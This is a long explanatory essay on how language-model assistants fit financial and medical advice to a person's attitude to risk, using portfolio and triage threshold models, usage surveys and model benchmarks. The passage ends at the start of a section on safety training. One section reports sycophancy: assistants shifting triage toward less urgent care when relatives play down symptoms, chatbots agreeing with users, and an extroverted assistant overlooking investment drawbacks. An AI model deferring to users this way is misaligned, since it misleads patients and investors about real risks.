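# Personalised decision support by language models in finance and healthcare, and the risks of mismatched risk assessment

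## What does it mean for advice to match a person's attitude to risk?

Personalised decision support is advice on a choice, fitted to the circumstances and wishes of the person who has to live with the result. Financial advisers, doctors and telephone helpline nurses have long given it. People now also ask for it from AI assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to questions). They ask how much of their savings to put in shares, whether chest pain can wait until Monday, or which of two treatments to have. Some professionals ask an assistant the same questions on behalf of a client or patient.

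Shares may rise or fall, and chest pain may come from a strained muscle or a heart attack, but people have to choose what to do before anyone knows which. A good adviser therefore needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much the person minds the bad ones. Advice matches a person's attitude to risk when it weighs the possible outcomes as that person would and keeps possible losses within what their circumstances allow.

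### Odds and values

Decision theorists describe an uncertain choice in terms of probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is, and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for a given person. Someone who puts the chance of a heart attack at 2% when the evidence supports 20% has made a mistake, and better evidence can correct it. But medical evidence can't correct someone for dreading a wasted night in a hospital corridor more than other people do, because that dread is a matter of utility, not probability.

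Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that two clinicians can agree on the probability that a patient needs emergency care and still recommend different things, because they differ on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary trip. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues also deny that any one weighting is right everywhere. A crowded city hospital and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones.

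The standard rule for putting probabilities and utilities together is expected utility. For each option, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

*Inequality and risk aversion in economies open to altruistic attitudes* (2015) traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century and notes that it agrees with the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Those axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another but don't specify what the person should value, so two people can satisfy the axioms, agree on every probability, and still choose differently.

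Theorists disagree about whether a person's attitude to risk is part of their utilities or separate from them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a dull restaurant, and both think they have a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable one and a certain table at the dull one. Nate takes the gamble and Kate doesn't. A strict expected-utility theorist has to say that Kate's utilities differ from Nate's, perhaps because she values a reliable evening for its own sake. The paper favours the view that the two have the same utilities but differ in how heavily they weigh a bad result, which rival theories such as risk-weighted expected utility allow. On either view, an adviser who knows only the odds and how Kate ranks the restaurants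 doesn't know enough to book her a table.

### A number for dislike of risk

For decisions about money, the usual approach represents a person's attitude to risk by the shape of their utility curve. Two coin tosses, adapted from Clatterbuck and colleagues with stakes in dollars, illustrate this. One pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The other pays $1,000,010 on heads and costs $1,000,001 on tails. Both gain $4.50 on average, but hardly anyone would treat them alike, because losing a million dollars would hurt most people far more than winning a million would help them. The curve represents this by getting flatter as wealth increases, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

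Relative risk aversion, written γ, is roughly the percentage by which the value of one more dollar falls when a person's wealth rises by 1%. For a utility function u and wealth x, it is defined as γ = −x·u″(x)/u′(x). It has no units, so it is the same whether wealth is measured in dollars or yen. Economists often assume that γ stays constant as a person gets richer, which gives the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ is 1.

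Suppose a coin toss will leave a person with total wealth of either $50,000 or $100,000, an average of $75,000. The smallest sure amount the person would accept in place of the gamble is called its certainty equivalent. For someone with γ = 0, who cares only about averages, this is $75,000. It falls to about $66,700 at γ = 2, $60,600 at γ = 4 and $55,100 at γ = 8, which is not far above the worse outcome. Because certainty equivalents express differences in attitude to risk as amounts of money, they can be used to measure the cost of bad advice.

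### How much to put in shares

Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson worked out in 1969 how an investor with a constant γ should divide savings between shares and a safe asset. Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* sets out the derivation (CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion). Let w be the fraction of savings in shares, μ the yearly return that the investor expects from shares above the safe rate, and σ their volatility, meaning the standard deviation of yearly returns. To a good approximation, the investor wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

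wμ − ½γσ²w²

The first term is the expected gain from holding shares. The deduction after it is the price of the risk, and it grows with the square of w, so that doubling the holding doubles the gain and quadruples the deduction. *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* (2021) describes the deduction as planning pessimistically for bad returns, with more pessimism the more risk-averse the investor and the riskier the portfolio. The maximum lies where one more dollar in shares adds as much to the gain as to the deduction:

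w* = μ/(γσ²)

Suppose shares are expected to beat the safe rate by 5 percentage points a year, with volatility of 18%. The variance σ² is then 0.0324, and the rule puts about 77% of savings in shares for an investor with γ = 2, 39% for γ = 4 and 19% for γ = 8. All three investors hold the same beliefs about the market, and each portfolio suits its own investor's attitude to risk. Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, proved the stronger result that, if share prices follow the standard random process, investors with quite different preferences can all use the same two funds, and only the split between them needs to vary. In this model, personal advice mainly has to get that split right.

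What does it cost to get it wrong? Subtracting the value of the portfolio a person holds from the value of the best one leaves a short formula for the loss in certainty-equivalent return per year:

loss = ½γσ²(w − w*)²

Hübner (2025), in *The Impact of Risk Mismatch on Personal Portfolio Performance*, derives an equivalent penalty in terms of volatility. With the numbers above, the formula gives these yearly losses:

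| | 77% in shares | 39% in shares | 19% in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with γ = 2 | 0 | 0.48% | 1.09% |
| Investor with γ = 4 | 0.96% | 0 | 0.24% |
| Investor with γ = 8 | 4.34% | 0.48% | 0 |

An investor with γ = 4 who receives the portfolio meant for γ = 2 loses 0.96% a year, or about $960 on savings of $100,000. This portfolio holds exactly twice the right amount of shares, so the deduction for risk equals the expected gain, and the investor would do as well with everything in the safe account. An investor with γ = 2 who receives the γ = 4 portfolio loses half as much, 0.48% a year. The gap between the portfolios is the same in both cases, but it matters more to the more cautious investor. For an investor with γ = 8, the riskiest portfolio is much worse than owning no shares at all.

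Because the loss depends on the square of the distance, large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones. Hübner describes an investor who wants volatility of 6% a year, in a market that pays 0.4 points of extra return for each point of volatility. A portfolio with 10% volatility costs this investor 0.53% a year, and one with 12% costs 1.20%, enough to cancel a fund manager's efforts to beat the market. Similar losses can arise when everybody is given the same portfolio. *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2016) studies two investors who must share one portfolio, much as members of many pension schemes do, and finds that the losses can be significant when their attitudes to risk are far apart.

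These results come from a simplified model. Merton's version assumes continuous trading without costs, and the simple rule leaves out wages and every risk except market risk. Hübner cites experimental evidence that people treat losses differently from gains, which a single γ does not capture, and adds that the coefficient means little to most customers. I would not read 39% as a recommendation for anybody. The model is more useful for showing how the harm depends on the size of the mismatch.

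An error about the odds can easily be mistaken for an error about the person. Suppose an investor has a risk aversion of γ = 4, and shares can be expected to beat the safe rate by 5 percentage points. An adviser who expects 10 points instead will put 77% of the investor's money in shares. An adviser who forecasts the market correctly but takes the investor's risk aversion to be γ = 2 will recommend the same portfolio. The client loses the same amount either way, but correcting the first error requires a better forecast, while correcting the second requires a better understanding of the client.

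### When to send someone to hospital

Many health decisions offer only two options, and here a probability threshold does the work that w* does in finance. Someone describes symptoms to an assistant, which can recommend the emergency department or recommend waiting. Let p be the probability that the case is an emergency. Waiting risks a missed emergency, with expected cost p × C(miss). Going risks a needless referral, with expected cost (1 − p) × C(needless). Going is better when the expected cost of waiting is the larger of the two, and rearranging gives the decision threshold:

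go if p > C(needless) / (C(needless) + C(miss))

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the threshold is one in six, about 17%, and if it is ten times as bad, one in eleven, about 9%.

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency, and a needless trip to hospital counts as one unit of harm. Going has an expected harm of 0.8 units at every ratio. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 units at 1:1, 1.0 at 5:1 and 2.0 at 10:1. The patient should therefore stay at home under the 1:1 ratio and go to hospital under the other two, even though the medical facts are the same.

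A mismatch in γ harms an investor whenever it moves the portfolio away from the right one, but a mismatch in cost ratio harms a patient only when it changes the advice. If a patient would weigh a missed emergency against a needless trip at 5:1, and the assistant weighs them at 1:1, the advice is wrong only when the chance of an emergency is between 17% and 50%. At 5% or 80%, both ratios lead to the same advice. The cases between the two thresholds are the doubtful ones, in which a person has most reason to ask. The harm from wrong advice grows with the probability within this range, from the equivalent of 0.2 needless trips at 20% to 1.4 at 40%.

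Doctors have reasoned about thresholds in this way for decades. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the method for treatment decisions, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) they extended it to cases where the doctor can still order a test. Their basic formula, 1/(1 + B/H), is the same as the one above, with B for the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H for the net harm of treating a healthy one. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm, which is worth giving at any probability of disease above 10%. It also reports a survey of 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, in which fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose. A version of the formula that added intuition and anticipated regret predicted their choices better than the plain expected-utility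 formula did.

The original threshold model left the patient's values implicit. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease, and the threshold rises in proportion to it. Suppose a drug seriously harms 2% of those who take it, and in people who have the disease it cuts the risk of a grave complication from 25% to 5%. A patient who minds both harms equally should take the drug when the probability of disease exceeds 2/20, or 10%. For a patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much, the threshold is 20%. If the probability of disease is 15%, the first patient should take the drug and the second should not, and more trial data on the drug would not remove this difference because it comes from their values.

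### Willing and able

So far "attitude to risk" has referred to a person's preferences. Advisers use the term risk tolerance for how much risk a person says they are willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss the person's income, savings, time and health can absorb. *Assessing suitability*, a guidance page from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, lists a client's attitude to investment risk and capacity for loss as separate things that an adviser must find out. An industry paper by Standard Life quotes the regulator's definition of capacity, the client's "ability to absorb falls in the value of their investment", and explains that attitude comes from the client's own answers while the adviser judges capacity.

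The Merton rule helps to show why a person's attitude to risk does not by itself determine how much they should hold in shares. Its simplest form assumes an investor with no wages. According to Johns Hopkins University's notes, perfectly safe future income can be treated as a lump sum of extra wealth, so long as the investor faces no limits on access to cash. Suppose a cautious person, with γ = 8, has $100,000 in savings and a secure salary worth $300,000 in today's money. The rule applies 19% to the whole $400,000, which puts about $77,000 in shares, or 77% of the savings. A retired person with the same savings and no other income would need a γ of 2 to hold that much. Real salaries are not perfectly safe, so the example overstates the effect, but a secure salary still raises the amount the rule puts in shares.

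Commitments, by contrast, reduce how much a person can put at risk. Suppose someone with γ = 2, a bold investor by temperament, has $100,000 and must pay out $80,000 of it next year. Only $20,000 is free to put at risk, and 77% of that is about $15,000. If an adviser considers only temperament and puts $77,000 in shares, a 40% fall in the market leaves the investor with about $69,000, which is less than the $80,000 due.

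Human advisers make this error too. In a 2011 review, the UK regulator, now the FCA, found that most advisers and investment managers considered a customer's attitude to risk, but many failed to take proper account of capacity for loss. The same error is possible in medicine. Two patients may be equally relaxed about waiting overnight with a doubtful symptom, but the delay is more dangerous for one who lives alone, three hours from a hospital.

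### Four ways for advice to miss

An assistant's advice can fail to fit a person because the assistant uses a wrong probability, assumes the wrong default risk attitude, relies on a misread or badly measured preference, or confuses willingness to take risk with capacity to bear it. A single recommendation seldom shows which error occurred. If an assistant tells the patient with a 20% chance of an emergency to stay at home, it may have estimated the chance at 10% and applied a sensible 5:1 ratio, or it may have estimated the chance correctly and applied a 1:1 ratio.

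A wrong probability is an error about the world. For example, the assistant may overestimate the return on shares or fail to recognise that a set of symptoms is dangerous. Correcting such errors requires better knowledge or better-calibrated estimates. Estimates are calibrated when, for example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance of being an emergency turn out to be emergencies. Asking people more about their wishes does not correct these errors.

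An assistant with the wrong default attitude to risk can do harm even when all its probabilities are right. Its recommendations imply some weighing of the outcomes even if nobody specifies one, and Yamin and colleagues see little reason to expect that weighing to match what patients or clinicians want. Defaults also differ between products. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), the answers from Google's Gemini matched those of a moderately risk-taking investor, Meta's Llama was more cautious, and OpenAI's GPT was moderately aggressive, with answers that varied the most. A person who switches assistants may therefore get a different portfolio even though nothing about them has changed.

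An assistant can also misjudge a client's risk preference by misinterpreting the client's answer or by relying on an answer that measures the preference poorly. For example, a client may say "medium risk" and mean something like γ = 4, while the assistant acts on γ = 2. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of households in a US panel chose a different answer to the same four-option risk question two years later. Some of them had really changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell in between, but an adviser who bases a portfolio on one such answer is still relying partly on noise.

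Finally, an assistant may correctly identify a person's willingness to take risk but consider little else. Ross and Lo (2026) found in *One Size Fits None* that the way several OpenAI models divided a portfolio among kinds of investment depended mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and very little on income. For the bold investor with the $80,000 bill, a more careful questionnaire about attitude would only confirm the wrong portfolio. The assistant has to ask what the money is for and when the person will need it.

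## Who takes such advice, and how do they act on it?

These four errors cause harm only when somebody acts on the advice. How much harm they cause depends on how closely the person follows it and what they would have done without it.

The formula for portfolio losses illustrates both points. Suppose an investor with γ = 4, who rightly holds 39% of their savings in shares, is advised to hold 77%. Following the advice fully costs them 0.96% a year. Going only halfway, to 58%, costs a quarter as much, 0.24%, because the loss grows with the square of the distance. A second investor with the same γ keeps everything in a savings account. Going halfway towards 77% brings this investor to the right share, 39%, so they benefit from the same advice that harms the first. To measure harm, researchers therefore have to observe what people do with an answer and compare them with people who had no assistant.

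### How many people ask

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, 34% used chatbots for health, 25% used them to find the cause of symptoms and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). In an earlier KFF poll, 32% had used them for health in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well assistants judge the urgency of a case, reports that 41% of the users in the KFF poll said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

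An assistant's cost ratio most directly affects people who ask it whether to see a doctor. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes one of them, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. A needless appointment is a greater burden for her than for someone with free afternoons, and an assistant can't take that into account unless she mentions it.

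Most people who use chatbots for health still see doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How many Americans use AI chatbots for medical advice?* reports a November 2025 Gallup survey in which 73% of US adults got medical advice from professionals at a practice they regularly visit and 16% got it from chatbots. But some users might get no advice at all without a chatbot. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) covers a separate Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among those who had used AI for health in the past month, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% that they could not pay, and 18% that they were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

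Estimates of AI use for personal finance vary more, mainly because the surveys ask different questions. In spring 2026, about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, according to AP's *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026). El Issa and Renter's *Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice. Risky or Rewarding?* reports that 26% of all Americans had asked a chatbot a personal finance question. When the data company JD Power surveyed 4,000 people, 40% said they had used AI to help manage their finances in the past three months. Many users' questions had little to do with investment risk. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that the largest group of users had overstretched budgets and asked how to make their money go further. A British survey of 1,000 adults gave a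 still higher figure, 55% over a year, but more than a third used AI mainly for budgeting and only 10% turned to it first, according to City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice*.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026, all of whom owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the next year. Of those surveyed, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if the advice went wrong. Although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone. The 38% figure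 records an opinion and does not show how many have invested this way.

People's use of a source of financial advice doesn't closely track their trust in it. AP reports that only 3% of American adults trust AI "a great deal" for managing money, while about eight in ten have at least some confidence in human advisers. Yet only a third of those who sought advice went to an adviser, who usually costs more than a chatbot. Among the youngest adults who sought advice, 14% went to an adviser and about a quarter asked AI.

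### The products

These surveys mostly concern general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Developers have begun to offer more specialised products. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health can draw on medical records that users connect to it, and Anthropic has also moved into health. Google has tested an agent in its Google Health app that prepares people for a doctor's appointment. Chinese patients can use medical assistants such as AQ and JD Health, as well as general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

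Robo-advisers have long used questionnaires to assign clients to standard portfolios, and some budgeting apps now link a chatbot to the user's bank accounts. Linked accounts or medical records can supply facts about risk capacity that a user forgets to mention, but they reveal little about how much a loss would bother the user.

### What gets lost in conversation

In a randomised study from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the problem, choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios,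 and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

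Accuracy was lost in both directions, from user to model and from model to user. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases on average, 26 percentage points less than when they worked alone. Participants' final answers included one less often still, by at least another 34 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, of which a third were right, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be right. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar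 words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These failures are separate from a mismatch in risk attitude, because the doctors had decided the right level of care in advance, without allowing for a patient's own cost ratio. But they limit what a better ratio could achieve. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, with or without a model. Adjusting the models to give missed emergencies more weight would have done little for people who had left out the alarming symptom or did not follow the advice.

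The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models' scores are out of date. People may still leave out as much information, but a newer experiment suggests that an assistant can recover a good deal of it by asking questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, among five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as questions the model chose itself.

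This is a large improvement in how well the assistant gets the information it needs from patients. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of diagnoses, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded and chose to do. Even after a better interview, patients still have to understand the assistant's answer.

Tests of other models also point to missing information as the main difficulty. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a model from the Qwen3 family answered 91% of one set of clinical cases correctly with full information and 69% with limited information and no chance to ask for more. *Hx2Dx* (2026) let models question simulated patients and order examinations, and concluded that gathering information limits current models more than reasoning does. When the models asked the right questions, weaker ones closed much of the gap with the strongest. Simulated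 patients are an imperfect substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, it named relevant conditions 61% of the time, far more often than the participants did, and its results barely predicted those of the participants.

Doctors have always had to draw out what patients don't think to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's experience and a usable description of it. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

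People who ask about money also leave things out, often their risk capacity. Someone who asks which fund to buy has no particular reason to mention an $80,000 bill due next year. In Fox 13's *Should you be using AI chatbots for financial advice?*, the head of Utah's securities division says that a licensed professional considers a client's risk tolerance, time horizon and retirement goals, but that a prompt may contain none of them. An assistant that answers at once has to assume the missing details, and the user may not notice.

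### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can recognise, and so ignore, advice that does not suit them. The study recruited 64 people at a university, of whom 60 gave usable data. Each participant read a short story about an investor's needs and then played that investor. One investor wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, another wanted steady income, and a third was willing to take risks on undervalued shares. An assistant built on the small model Llama-3.1 8B interviewed each participant, then discussed four companies with them. The participant then ranked the companies, and the researchers compared the ranking with a financial expert's.

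The interviews recovered 70% of the investors' preferences on average. A human expert recovered 85%, and guessing would have given 50%. Nearly all of the gap came from one investor:

| Investor | Human expert | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |

Some errors began with participants who confused growth shares with value shares or made conflicting requests. One wanted companies that sell non-essential consumer goods but also wanted to avoid companies that rise and fall with the economy, as sellers of such goods tend to do. A good adviser would point out the conflict and ask which wish mattered more. The assistant was more likely in such cases to record a preference the participant had not expressed.

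The assistant's misreadings affected participants' decisions. The researchers measured how closely participants' rankings agreed with the expert's, using a correlation that runs from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order). When the assistant had no information about the investor, the rankings barely agreed (0.11). When a personalised assistant had captured more than half of the investor's preferences correctly, agreement rose to 0.48. When it had captured half or fewer, agreement fell to −0.23, which was worse than with no personalisation.

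Participants did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated the impersonal assistant 5.76 for understanding their needs and the personalised one 5.72. The researchers also compared an assistant with an extroverted manner to one with a conscientious manner. Participants agreed less with the expert after talking to the extroverted assistant (0.12, against 0.26 for the conscientious one), but they were more willing to use it again (5.46 against 4.89).

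With about 30 people in each comparison and only four companies to rank, the difference in ranking between the two personalities may be partly due to chance. The difference in willingness to use them again has stronger statistical support. The experiment also used a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably interview better. The participants' failure to notice bad advice depends less on the model, but they were playing a role with none of their own money at stake, and might object sooner if their savings were at risk.

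A newer health study is more encouraging. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a plain chatbot with two versions of Google's appointment-preparation agent. Participants who used the agent were more likely to feel prepared and satisfied than those who used the chatbot. Independent clinicians also rated the agent's conversations as more thorough and better fitted to each patient's health, and judged both kinds of assistant to be similarly high in medical safety. Users in this study preferred the better product, but the difference between a structured interview and a plain chatbot is easy to see. A portfolio that is twice as risky as it should be can look reasonable, so users may not notice the problem.

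### When the assistant goes along with the user

An assistant should accept what a person says about their own values. If a user says that a temporary loss would not trouble them, that is evidence of their attitude to risk, though not of their capacity for loss. If the same user says that shares always recover within a year, the assistant should disagree, because that is a false claim about the world. An assistant that agrees too readily can treat a user's hopes as facts.

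The clearest evidence that other people's opinions can shift advice on risk comes from a test of ChatGPT Health. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when the case description included family or friends who played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* gives an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. The test also forced the model to pick from lettered options, which *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) says can itself cause errors.

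A small concession can change the advice in a borderline case. In the earlier example, the patient has a 20% chance of an emergency, and the assistant recommends hospital above a threshold of 17% because it treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as an unnecessary trip. If a husband's remark that it is probably nothing lowers the assistant's estimate to 15%, the recommendation changes from hospital to home. Some adjustment may be justified, since the husband can see the patient and the assistant can't. But his remark may also reflect reluctance to drive to hospital at midnight.

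The evidence is weaker for financial advice. In Fox 13's report, the researcher behind a LendingTree survey warns that chatbots almost always tell users they are right, and advises people to ask for very conservative answers. That might reduce flattery, but a chatbot could also respond with a cautious portfolio, which would still be wrong for a bold investor. Takayanagi and colleagues did not directly test whether assistants agreed with users, but they found that their extroverted assistant used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks of an investment. A developer who chose between the study's two assistant personalities by asking users which they would use again would have picked the extroverted one.

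### What people do with the advice

Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they dealt with conditions from kidney stones to cancer. The patients used whichever AI assistants they liked and kept diaries, with 587 entries about consultations. Of these, 478 concerned only an assistant, 80 an assistant and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician. The researchers paid patients for each of these entries, which may have encouraged use, and the patients were mostly young women with degrees who already knew the technology. The figures are therefore a poor guide to patients in general, but the diaries show how these patients acted on advice.

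Several patients acted directly on assistants' advice. A woman with an inflamed ear went to hospital for an examination after two assistants stressed how serious the problem might be. Another patient, whose doctor had recommended a course of light and ozone therapy, decided to have only one round that month because an assistant had warned that more could cause damage. She later discussed this with her doctor, who accepted it. A third, under pressure to schedule surgery the same day, held off to talk it over with her family and an assistant. In all three cases the assistant's risk assessment affected a treatment decision, and in two it competed with a doctor's.

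Patients also noticed when the assistant's weighing of risks did not suit them. The woman with the ear problem complained on another day that she wanted advice on caring for herself at home, but the assistant kept telling her to see a doctor immediately. She may have been wrong about the danger, or the assistant may have assumed a higher cost ratio than hers. Some patients compared several assistants' answers before deciding, which helps against random errors but not against a default they all share.

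Cao and colleagues warn of "misplaced calm", in which a gentle and thorough explanation reassures someone who needs urgent care. The concern is plausible, because nearly every patient wrote in their diaries about feeling reassured. But the diaries cannot show how often the reassurance was wrong, and the study had no comparison group to show what the patients would otherwise have done.

People act on financial advice as well. WLRN describes an IT manager in Ohio who asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to reduce his debts or add to his retirement account, and took its suggestion of the retirement account. In El Issa and Renter's survey, 39% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it had helped their finances, and 29% said it had hurt them.

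These answers are a poor measure of whether the advice suited people, because they can see whether they gained or lost money but not how a different portfolio would have done. In a rising market, an investor with γ = 4 who holds 77% in shares will probably report that the advice helped. This investor may not discover the mismatch until the market falls, whereas a patient who wrongly stays at home may find out within hours.

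## Do language models have attitudes to risk of their own?

If an assistant always leaned towards caution by the same amount, its developer could measure that bias once and correct for it, but one measurement is of little use if the bias changes with the wording of the question. Researchers have looked for a stable default risk attitude by offering models lotteries and investments, giving them the questionnaires that brokers give to clients, or inferring the cost ratio that would explain a model's decisions.

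### Lotteries and investments

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models how much of $10 they would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling or losing the money. Most answered cautiously, though some chose to gamble. Because the asset's average gain is zero, anyone even slightly averse to risk should invest nothing, so the answers can't distinguish mild caution from extreme caution.

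*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the latest version of the study, expands the tests to 50 models and five tasks, each repeated 100 times. The $10 question now offers a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it, an average gain of 15.5 cents on the dollar. Some models staked everything each time, and others staked little or nothing. The models' ranking by risk-taking held up fairly well at higher stakes. In a task that split money between a share index fund and Treasury bonds, the original ranking explained 95% of the variation in the ranking at 100 times the stakes. In two tasks that were more abstract, it explained about half.

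These tasks can rank models, but the answers are hard to convert into a γ. An investor with γ = 1 who owned nothing except the $10 should stake about 62 cents of it. An investor with γ = 4 and $50,000 in savings should stake the whole $10, because losing it would hardly matter. The prompt doesn't mention any other wealth, so a stake of $1 could come from an investor with a low γ and no other money, or from one with savings and an extremely high γ.

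Ouyang and colleagues downloaded their open models in January 2025. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In their basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (which have no stated value) and a sure number of tokens. The researchers vary the sure amount to find where the model switches, which gives its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 on their scale. OpenAI's full-size models have moved steadily towards that score, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

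The same models are less risk-neutral about large sums. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times their average value, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. The discount in the table is how far below the average a sure payment could fall before the model refused it. The last column, calculated from those discounts, gives the γ of a person who would accept the same discount if the $10 million gamble were their entire wealth.

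| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Implied γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 8B | under 4% | under 4% | near 0 |

All of these models are less risk-averse at $10 million than the least risk-averse of the three investors in the earlier portfolio example (γ = 2). But no constant γ describes them. If γ were constant, a person with $50,000 who gave up 5% of a $10 gamble to avoid the risk would need a γ of about 2,000, and would never buy a share. A firm that tested an assistant only on small sums would underestimate how cautious it becomes with large ones.

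Buchanan and Foster (2026) reached a different result in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The 12 models they tested chose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and volatility, and all 12 were risk-averse. This may be partly because the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering. The investment setting may also matter, since it makes even newer models more cautious.

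### Does safety training make models cautious?

Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, and this training could plausibly also affect the models' decisions about money. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, a small model that had received little safety training. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further, on about 60 examples each of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the approved answer is a refusal.

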